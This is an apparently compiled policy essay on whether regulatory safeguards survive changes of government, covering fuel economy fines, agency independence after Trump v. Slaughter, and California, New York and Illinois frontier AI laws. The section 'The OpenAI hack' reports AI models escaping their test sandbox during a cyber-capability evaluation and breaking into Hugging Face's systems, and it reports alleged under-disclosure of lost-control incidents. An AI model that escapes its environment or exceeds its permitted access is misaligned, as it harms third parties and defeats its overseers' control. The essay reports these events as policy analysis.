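A company designing its 2019 models couldn't know what the fuel economy fine would be until years after it had sold them. Some carmakers paid, because large vehicles were profitable enough to cover the penalty. Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025) reports that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024. Regulators then told carmakers they would face no fines for models going back to 2022.

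In September 2026 the government also weakened the fuel economy standards themselves. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, covers model years 2022 to 2031, so it changes the standards even for cars already on the road. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) puts the expected average for 2031 at 34.9 mpg, down from 50.4.

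The reversal cost money for companies that had done more than the rules required. A carmaker that beats the standards earns credits, which it can sell to one that falls short. Ford (2025) told investors that its commitments to buy credits had fallen by nearly $1.5 billion. General Motors expected to save up to $750 million in 2026, according to Fox Business' *GM takes $7B hit after shifting EV strategy due to slowing demand*. Rivian, which makes only electric vehicles, sold credits. *Rivian warns of $100 million revenue hit after Trump eases fuel economy* reports that credits brought in 6.5% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, and that it expected to sell no more credits that year.

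Carmakers may have missed the standards because they foresaw the repeal, but Americans' taste for large vehicles could explain the shortfall just as well. Either way, carmakers can now see that the companies that fell short after 2022 went unpunished, and that will affect how they treat the next standard.

Carmakers also have to consider that the fines could come back. *Trump may have created an accidental EV mandate* (Chemnick, 2026) describes their alarm in February 2026, when the Energy Department cut the credit for each electric vehicle by 85% without notice. With fines at zero, the change has no immediate cost, but an industry official called it "a more 2029-oriented issue", meaning that a Democratic government could restore the penalties. General Motors complained that lowering the credit would undermine investments it had made between 2019 and 2024. Carmakers can therefore lose money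 whether they plan for a rule to survive or to be repealed.

### Carmakers that chose stricter rules

In July 2019, while Trump's first administration was preparing to loosen emission standards for cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut the emissions of the cars they sold nationwide, with further cuts every year through model year 2026. This looks irrational on a narrow reading of the formula, since they volunteered for costs that the federal government was about to remove.

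The California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards* emphasizes that the deal gave automakers the certainty they needed to invest. Mary Nichols, who led the agency, also thought they wanted to avoid the "bad publicity" of a rollback, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). IVN's *Five automakers finalize deal with California to clean up car emissions* explains that the deal gave the companies an extra year and more flexibility than the stricter rules California could impose if it won in court. Volvo had joined by the time the deal was final.

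The carmakers that accepted California's terms did so as insurance, because they expected that a court or the next president might well bring the stricter rules back. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler made the opposite bet and backed Trump's side in court. General Motors switched sides within three weeks of the 2020 election, a clear response to a change in s.

Truck makers later made a similar deal with California, but it broke down when the federal government turned against the state's rules. After Congress overturned California's clean truck rule in June 2025, four manufacturers sued to get out of the deal. Their lawyers said they were "caught in the crossfire" between the state and the Justice Department, according to E&E News' *Truck manufacturers sue to dissolve ZEV sales agreement with California*. California sued them that October for violating the agreement, as Transport Topics'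 *California Sues OEMs Over Clean Truck Partnership* reports. The engine maker Cummins, which wasn't part of the lawsuit, delayed a new diesel engine because of the uncertainty, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

The deals suggest that companies value stability, though probably less than they say. Ford told investors in 2025 that it supported "a single durable national emission standard", but in the same remarks it welcomed the savings from looser rules.

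### What AI developers have done

The best-documented response by AI companies is open lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which gave the companies much of what they wanted.

A company that had done nothing to prepare for those duties saved money and broke no law. It is unclear how many companies waited because they expected politicians to change the rules. The technical standards were late, so a company that wanted to comply early often didn't know exactly what to do. To an outsider, its delay would look the same as that of a company waiting for the rules to change.

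Developers of general-purpose AI models had to decide publicly whether to sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to show them how to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. So did Mistral, which asked for a pause in applying the Act the same summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

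Refusing to sign wasn't a breach, because a developer may show in other ways that it complies. There is also no public evidence that Meta refused because it expected the EU to retreat. The early signatures are easier to explain, because companies had little reason to bet on a reversal. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, but after that a fine could reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $5 billion for Meta on its 2024 figures. With a fine that large, spending $10 million on compliance makes sense if s × d is above just 0.002.

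American developers have cooperated with the US institute through voluntary testing agreements, without the threat of a fine. Other benefits must explain this cooperation. The companies get expert help in finding flaws and stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were as diligent about the compulsory reports under Biden's order once Trump had promised to repeal it, because the reports were confidential.

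There is very little evidence that AI developers deliberately break rules because they expect a reversal. The most prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law by releasing a model without the safeguards OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was about what the policy meant. Nobody showed that the company was counting on the law's repeal.

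The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few binding rules on frontier AI have been in force long enough for anyone to break them, and an outsider would struggle to detect a skipped test. The rules so far have also mostly required reports and tests, which large developers can afford and often want to do anyway. But a rule that required them to protect model weights against foreign intelligence services might force them to rebuild data centers at great expense, with little visible benefit to customers. They would have as much reason to wait for the next election as the power companies had to wait for the court.

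## Can a statute or an independent agency protect AI safeguards from a new government?

A company deciding whether to obey a rule considers how likely the rule is to survive and to be enforced. Congress can make a safeguard more likely to survive by putting it in a statute, but it has less control over enforcement. In the earlier example, compliance costs $10 million and the fine is $50 million. If the rule has a 95% chance of surviving and regulators punish half of all violations, breaking it costs $23.75 million on average, so complying is cheaper. If the statute is just as likely to survive but a new government punishes only one violation in ten, the average cost of breaking it falls to $4.75 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

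Congress has traditionally dealt with this problem by giving enforcement to an agency the president can't easily control. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the usual design for such agencies is unconstitutional, so anyone drafting an AI law now has to look for other protections.

### Why repeal is hard

Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, even a party that controls both chambers and the White House can fail to repeal a law. By 2017 Republicans had spent seven years promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. They avoided the 60-vote requirement by using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of senators change taxes and spending. Their last attempt that July got 49 votes, one short.

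Reconciliation is a poor way to repeal a duty to test AI models, because it covers only provisions that mainly affect the budget. It works better against a law's fines and funding. Five months after the health care repeal failed, Congress used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for being uninsured to zero. In July 2025 it did the same to abolish the fuel economy fines and to cut the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, by almost half. Congress could likewise leave a testing duty in law but remove the fine for ignoring it.

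### Hollowing out a law

A president who can't repeal a law can dismiss the people who carry it out, withhold their funding, stop enforcing it or reinterpret it. Trump's second administration used these methods in 2025 against three agencies that existed under acts of Congress.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, lost the most. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office. By March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had canceled 83% of the agency's programs, and in July the State Department took over what was left. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let stand an order that the government pay about $2 billion for work aid groups had already done. But in September it allowed the administration to withhold another $4 billion that Congress had set aside. The White House had asked Congress to cancel this money so late in the budget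 year that the funds would expire before Congress had to answer. The justices thought the aid groups probably could not sue under the 1974 law that limits such withholding.

The administration admitted that only Congress could abolish the Education Department, but it cut the staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. A federal judge ordered the department to take the dismissed workers back because it could no longer do what the law required without them. The Supreme Court suspended that order in July 2025 without giving a reason, and the department later began handing programs to other departments.

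The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau seemed better protected because its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than the yearly budget. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop work and requested no money from the Federal Reserve. The administration then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees. A judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but in December the full appeals court threw out the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. The law entitles the bureau to a share of the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and government lawyers also offered a new interpretation, that a central bank running at a loss has none. A judge rejected this on December 30, and Vought requested money in January 2026.

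The bureau kept most of its staff because a court acted before the dismissals took effect. At USAID, most of the work had stopped long before any court could reach a final judgment. Quick court action would matter even more for an AI agency the size of the US institute, with about 30 employees. A judge can order the government to offer people their jobs back, but by then frontier developers may have hired them.

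Courts can do even less when an agency does not enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation, partly because every agency must choose how to use its limited resources. A new government could therefore keep an AI law and a fully staffed office to enforce it, but open no cases.

### Loper Bright and new readings of old laws

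Before 2024, a new government could often change what a law required by having an agency read it differently. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, even if it reversed the agency's earlier one. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) tell instructors in *Summer 2026 Fourth Edition Update Memo* that the ruling fundamentally changes how they will have to teach the subject.

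The dispute over internet providers suggests that Loper Bright can stop a policy from reversing when the presidency changes party. The Federal Communications Commission can regulate "telecommunications services" strictly but has much less power over "information services". It classified home internet access as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2017 and as a telecommunications service again in 2024, each time in line with the president's party. Appeals courts deferred to the agency and upheld the first two decisions. In January 2025 an appeals court applied Loper Bright to the third and ruled that internet access is an information service, so a future Democratic commission will find it hard to reclassify it.

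That decision made policy steadier by settling it in favor of less regulation. The outcome for an AI law would likewise depend on which reading the judges preferred. Loper Bright also does little to steady policy where Congress deliberately leaves a choice to an agency. If a law lets an official decide which precautions are "adequate", the next official can usually decide differently, as long as the new choice is lawful and the official explains it.

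Loper Bright may even encourage drift, because agencies will find it harder to stretch an old law to cover a new danger. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raises a similar concern about the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft let the US institute penalize a developer that failed to hire an auditor, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. The institute might try to fill the gap with its general rulemaking power. Bullock thinks courts have become too skeptical of such efforts for this to be reliable, and wants Congress to write a penalty for inadequate precautions into the law.

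### What independence adds

Congress has used four main protections to insulate agencies from the president. Removal protection bars the president from dismissing an agency's leaders without a stated cause. Staggered fixed terms slow their replacement. On a five-member board with seven-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president fills about three in four years. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, so a president can normally count on filling only two seats in that time. Party limits stop a president from filling every seat with members of one party. Separate funding makes it harder to cut off an agency's money, although Vought showed that this protection can fail if the agency's head won't request the funds.

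The best evidence on whether independence works comes from central banks. A government facing an election is tempted to lower interest rates, which can create jobs now but cause inflation later. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and one solution is to let officials who don't need votes set rates.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and scored the independence of their central banks from 1 to 4. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which scored lowest. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to worsen either.

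Critics doubted that central bank independence caused lower inflation. Adam Posen argued that banks and other lenders dislike inflation and, where they have political influence, obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence had no clear relation to inflation in developing countries, where governments often replaced central bank governors regardless of the law. Inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often.

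An AI agency would be harder to protect from a new government than a central bank. People can judge a central bank by monthly inflation figures, but there is no agreed measure of the risk from frontier models. Financial markets also react badly to attacks on a central bank. In April 2025 shares and the dollar fell after Trump attacked Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and the next day Trump said he had no intention of firing him. Markets would probably react less strongly to the dismissal of an AI regulator. An AI agency would therefore depend more on legal protection against the removal of its leaders, which is now mostly unavailable in the United States.

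### Trump v. Slaughter

The case began at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five members with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. A 1914 law let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds, but wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in a district court, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case.

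She had a 90-year-old precedent on her side. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC member who had refused to resign. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to fire its members. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

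In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so others have to help. Roberts argued that they answer to the president, and the president to voters, only if the president can fire them at will. He relied on the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments on the understanding that presidents could remove their heads, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's firing of a postmaster.

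Roberts then noted that the FTC writes binding rules under some 80 statutes, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. Later cases had treated all of these as executive power, so almost nothing remained of the reasoning in Humphrey's Executor. He called that decision "a result in search of a rationale" and overruled whatever was left of it. Slaughter objected that Congress had relied on the precedent. Roberts answered that shielding agencies from the president had often just made them more obedient to Congress, and that Congress can't acquire a power by using it for a long time.

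The majority left some bodies out of its ruling. Roberts wrote that an office which only investigates and informs may have no executive power, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. He did not decide whether the ruling covers specialist courts such as the Tax Court. He also suggested that the Federal Reserve may be different, to the extent that it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that presidents didn't fully control. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this passage. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts made no such exception for agencies like the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination.

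On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, which arose from Trump's attempt to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision upheld the governors' removal protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it narrow and stresses that Trump had not let Cook argue her case. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026), the vote was 5 to 4 and Roberts got the history of the early banks wrong. If so, a single new justice could endanger even the Federal Reserve's exception.

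Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution doesn't settle when a president may fire officials, and that elected politicians should decide. For about 140 years presidents had signed laws creating bipartisan commissions with protected members. She agreed that accountability to the president is valuable, but thought that continuity and impartial administration are too, and that judges are badly placed to weigh these values. She also asked why, under the majority's reasoning, only the Federal Reserve should be exempt.

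Sotomayor's most practical point is that the other protections depend on removal protection. A president who can fire members at will can cut short their fixed terms and get around a party limit by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC was down to two members when the Court ruled. A new president could previously fill about three seats on a five-member board in four years, but can now clear all five on the first day. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for a body that licenses dangerous AI, among the agencies affected.

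Slaughter also makes it riskier to give an AI agency strong powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, wrote separately that Congress had given independent agencies the power to make rules and judge cases on the assumption that presidents wouldn't control them. Presidents now have those powers and will probably veto any attempt by Congress to take them back. He called this a "ratchet" because Congress can give a power away by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to recover it over a veto. If Congress let a commission pull AI models off the market, every future president would control that power and could use it to punish a particular developer.

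The ruling may affect more than agency heads. The ABA Journal quotes Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, who found the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. The majority didn't say whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which upheld protection for a special prosecutor, has not been formally overruled, but *A President Unbound* argues that *Slaughter* in effect overruled more than *Humphrey's Executor*. Gorsuch also notes that in 2026 the government moved tens of thousands more jobs into a category without the usual civil service protection. The category covers policy-making positions, which could include specialists who write AI safety standards.

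Companies may also use the ruling to challenge the agencies' powers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* expects them to argue in court that an agency that loses its independence should lose its powers too, because Congress wouldn't have granted them otherwise. In earlier cases the Court removed only the unlawful protection and left the rest of the law in place. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in an AI law that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one provision.

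### What Congress can still do

Most of the remaining tools make a safeguard depend less on whoever runs the agency. Congress can put duties directly on developers, so that they apply even if nobody writes a rule. This would have helped Biden's reporting requirement, which ended when his order was revoked, because Commerce hadn't finished its rule. But a duty without supporting rules can be easy to satisfy. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's publication law by describing its precautions briefly and in general terms. A regulator could require more detail, but a hostile one could drop that requirement.

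A statutory deadline helps protect a safeguard if the duty is specific. Federal law lets courts compel an agency to take an action that it has unlawfully withheld, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that this applies only to a definite step that the law requires. A judge could therefore enforce a duty to publish the test results for every covered model within 60 days, but not a duty to "promote the safe development of AI". The order would require the agency to publish results, but not to test the models well.

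A private right to sue is the most direct remedy when a government doesn't enforce a law. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue polluters, and sue the Environmental Protection Agency for missing a mandatory duty. An AI law could do the same, and the USAID case shows what can happen when a law is unclear about who may sue. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. A hospital would qualify if a model had broken into its network, while a citizen worried about a future catastrophe probably wouldn't, so the law would work better after an accident than before one.

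Publication requirements partly avoid this problem. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue because they lacked information they believed election law required a lobbying group to disclose. If a statute entitled the public to see safety reports, people who needed the reports might be able to sue for them. Such a requirement would also have made it much harder for the White House to silence the US institute in June 2026, since an order to stop publishing would have broken the law.

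Congress can also require developers to hire outside auditors, whom a new president can't dismiss. Bullock warns that if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. His remedy is federal licensing, with minimum standards and rules on conflicts of interest. Licensing makes the auditors more reliable under a good regulator, but a bad regulator could use it to weaken them, for instance by licensing lenient firms. Congress could limit this risk by writing the main conflict-of-interest rules into the statute.

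Senate confirmation remains available, and the Congressional Research Service suggests two other tools for agencies with several members. A quorum rule stops an agency from acting when too few members are present, and a supermajority rule can require votes from both parties. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, at most three for one party, and needed four votes to weaken a safety rule. If a new president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three couldn't weaken the rule until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president could still nominate allies who nominally belonged to the other party, so the four-vote requirement would delay a determined government but might not stop it.

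These tools can also paralyze an agency. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and couldn't decide cases for most of the year. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A supermajority requirement that applied only to weakening a safeguard would do less damage than one that applied to every decision.

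The most promising option that Slaughter leaves open is a body that investigates and informs. Congress already has one, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and answers to Congress. A similar office could test frontier models and publish the results, and the White House would have no authority to stop it. It couldn't fine a developer or block a release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive work to an official whom only Congress can remove. Developers might also be slower to share unreleased models with it than with a department that issues contracts and export licenses.

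Placing an AI testing office under Congress would protect it from a new president but leave it exposed to new majorities in the House and Senate. The Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority ended its funding.

### The Office of AI Security

Representative Lori Trahan's November proposals included an Office of AI Security. If the office takes on the tasks that the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave to a new under secretary of commerce, the earlier drafts show which parts of the office a hostile government would try to weaken.

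| Method of attack | Protection in the drafts so far | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Statutory duties on developers | The June draft's main duties would have expired after three years |
| Withholding money | The June draft authorized $100 million a year | Congress must still provide the money, and a president may not spend it |
| Dismissal | None that clearly survives the courts | The president could replace a hostile or inconvenient head |
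| Non-enforcement | Outside assessors and published reports | The government licenses the assessors |
| New interpretation | Computing and spending thresholds in the text | Officials could raise the computing threshold and rewrite detailed rules |

The office would be much better protected against repeal than against the other methods. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and a new government is less likely to target a law that both parties helped to write.

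Trump v. Slaughter changes less for this office than for a commission. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2020, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that Congress can't protect the single head of an agency with significant executive power from being fired at will. An official below the Commerce secretary might count as a lower-ranking officer, whom Congress can sometimes protect. But the Court has described that exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, so someone who writes rules for frontier developers would probably not qualify.

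A lack of money and staff is a more immediate problem. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the July bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than the US institute would have had under the June draft. Bullock thinks building federal expertise is one of the main reasons to pass a law, since the government can't acquire it in a few days when a crisis comes. An office that starts small would give a friendly government little expertise to use, and a hostile government could quickly remove its staff.

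Congress could fix several of these weaknesses without giving the office any independence. It could let the office lower the computing threshold on its own but raise it only with Congress's approval. It could provide several years of funding at once and have the money transferred automatically, so that an unwilling director couldn't block it by refusing to request it. It could also require the office's scientists to publish their findings by a fixed date, with a narrow exception for details that would help attackers. A president could still appoint a head who did the minimum, but the developers' duties and the flow of information would continue.

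### Removal protection in other countries

Slaughter is a ruling on the US Constitution and has no effect in other countries. Since 2011, a British chancellor has needed the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. Parliament could give the head of the UK institute the same protection in a short act. A later government with a majority could repeal the act, but that would require an open vote in Parliament, whereas a minister can currently redirect the institute without one.

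EU countries can offer stronger protection, because EU law limits what a national government may do. After Viktor Orbán's party won Hungary's 2010 election, the new government replaced the data protection commissioner's office with a new authority at the start of 2012, which ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two and a half years early. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this had broken EU law. By then the commissioner's original term had only a few months left, and he never got the job back.

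The EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to act independently, but the European Commission enforces the duties on frontier developers through its AI Office. The office's head has no special protection against dismissal, so a new Commission could replace that person without amending the Act.

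## Can US state laws hold when federal policy reverses?

Safeguards in state law can survive a change of policy in Washington because a president, who can now fire the heads of most federal agencies, has no power over California's governor or attorney general. Congress or a federal court can still override state laws. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending the main federal duty on frontier developers. Eight months later California put new duties on the same companies, and New York and Illinois followed.

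State laws can protect people in other states because a developer usually trains one model and sells it nationwide. Following the strictest large state's rule everywhere is often simpler than treating each state differently, which also helped extend California's 2019 deal with carmakers nationwide. KPMG (2026) suggests that the frontier laws could become a "de facto" national standard. This effect is strongest for a duty to publish, since anyone can read a safety plan that a company posts for Californians. It is weaker for a ban on one feature, because a company may be able to switch the feature off in that state alone.

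### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect a year after California's. Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in mid-2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated, because the laws share their scope, definitions and core duties.

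All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. CSIS found only three such models, made by xAI and OpenAI, in public estimates from May 2026. The real number is probably higher, because developers rarely reveal how much computing power they used.

The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which California and New York define as those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on the risks of each new model. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California also requires them to send the state regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

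The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws in more detail.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours (CSIS gives 15 days) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
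| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Under these laws, a developer writes its own framework and faces penalties for breaking the promises in it. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules and that the disclosures will help them learn. The weakness is that a developer can promise very little, or rewrite its framework and publish the change.

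### The OpenAI hack

California's SB 53 did little in its first major test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with their safety filters switched off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Yet on August 10 an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

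KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that an incident generally has to injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm to be reportable under the law, SB 53. The law also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. A company shouldn't have to report every alarming thing a model does in a well-sealed test, but the exclusion made no exception for a test that damaged another company's systems. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

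California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws instead. He opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on November 16 for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

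Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be only $400,000. A court could instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

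There is no public sign of a fine under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project's complaint in February concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The law was written for this kind of case, because the question was whether a developer had followed its own framework.

### Washington's attempts to block state laws

Congress nearly stopped these laws before any of them existed. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. It would have broadly barred states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models. Negotiators later offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

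In November, Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws by attaching a measure to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In a letter, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*), and Congress passed the bill in December without the measure.

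On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration justified this partly by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. The label fits the RAISE Act badly, because the act deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

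Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier AI law that summer.

Private companies brought the best-documented court cases, which concern other AI laws. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the law destroys trade secrets. A ruling for xAI could encourage developers to challenge SB 53, although SB 53 lets them redact their frameworks.

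In July 2026 xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling was a defeat for the administration, but it is little evidence of whether a court would uphold a state law on frontier AI.

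The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was a more serious threat than the lawsuits, because Congress clearly has the power to displace state rules on a product sold nationwide. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. The draft would have exempted laws that apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could probably still have brought his case against OpenAI.

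The draft would have replaced the state duties with similar federal ones. It was stronger in one respect, because its definition of a serious incident didn't require actual harm and so might have covered the Hugging Face attack. State attorneys general could also have asked courts to stop violations of the federal law, which would have been valuable if a later president had declined to enforce it.

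If Congress preempted the state laws and a new government then stopped enforcing the federal replacement, states would be unable to use their own rules, and developers would face less supervision than if Congress had done nothing. July's FRONTIER Act is narrower but carries the same risk, because it preempts the core duties of all three laws.

Congress could make federal law a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. State laws would then still apply if the federal government weakened its own law or stopped enforcing it. Developers would resist this mainly because many of them want a single national rule.

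### How different are the rules?

Developers and their allies argue that 50 sets of rules would be costly and confusing. This is a reasonable worry about state AI laws as a whole, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from chatbots to hiring. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports a similar objection from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, to two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026. The group said a California-specific system would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws but also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

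The objection is much weaker for the three frontier laws. A developer could mostly satisfy them with one framework, one report per model, a 72-hour reporting deadline and the audit that Illinois requires. It would still have some extra paperwork, such as ownership filings in New York and Illinois. A developer that sells in Europe has to do much of this work anyway, because the EU's rules are broader.

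Mandated transparency also has support outside the Democratic Party. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The laws could still diverge. A bill in Michigan would set its threshold by spending, covering a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model and over $100 million on models in the past year. If several large states adopted similar tests, the industry's complaint would become more convincing. For now, the similarity of the laws is a reason to copy them into federal law, and it gives Congress little reason to override them before doing so.

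### States that changed course

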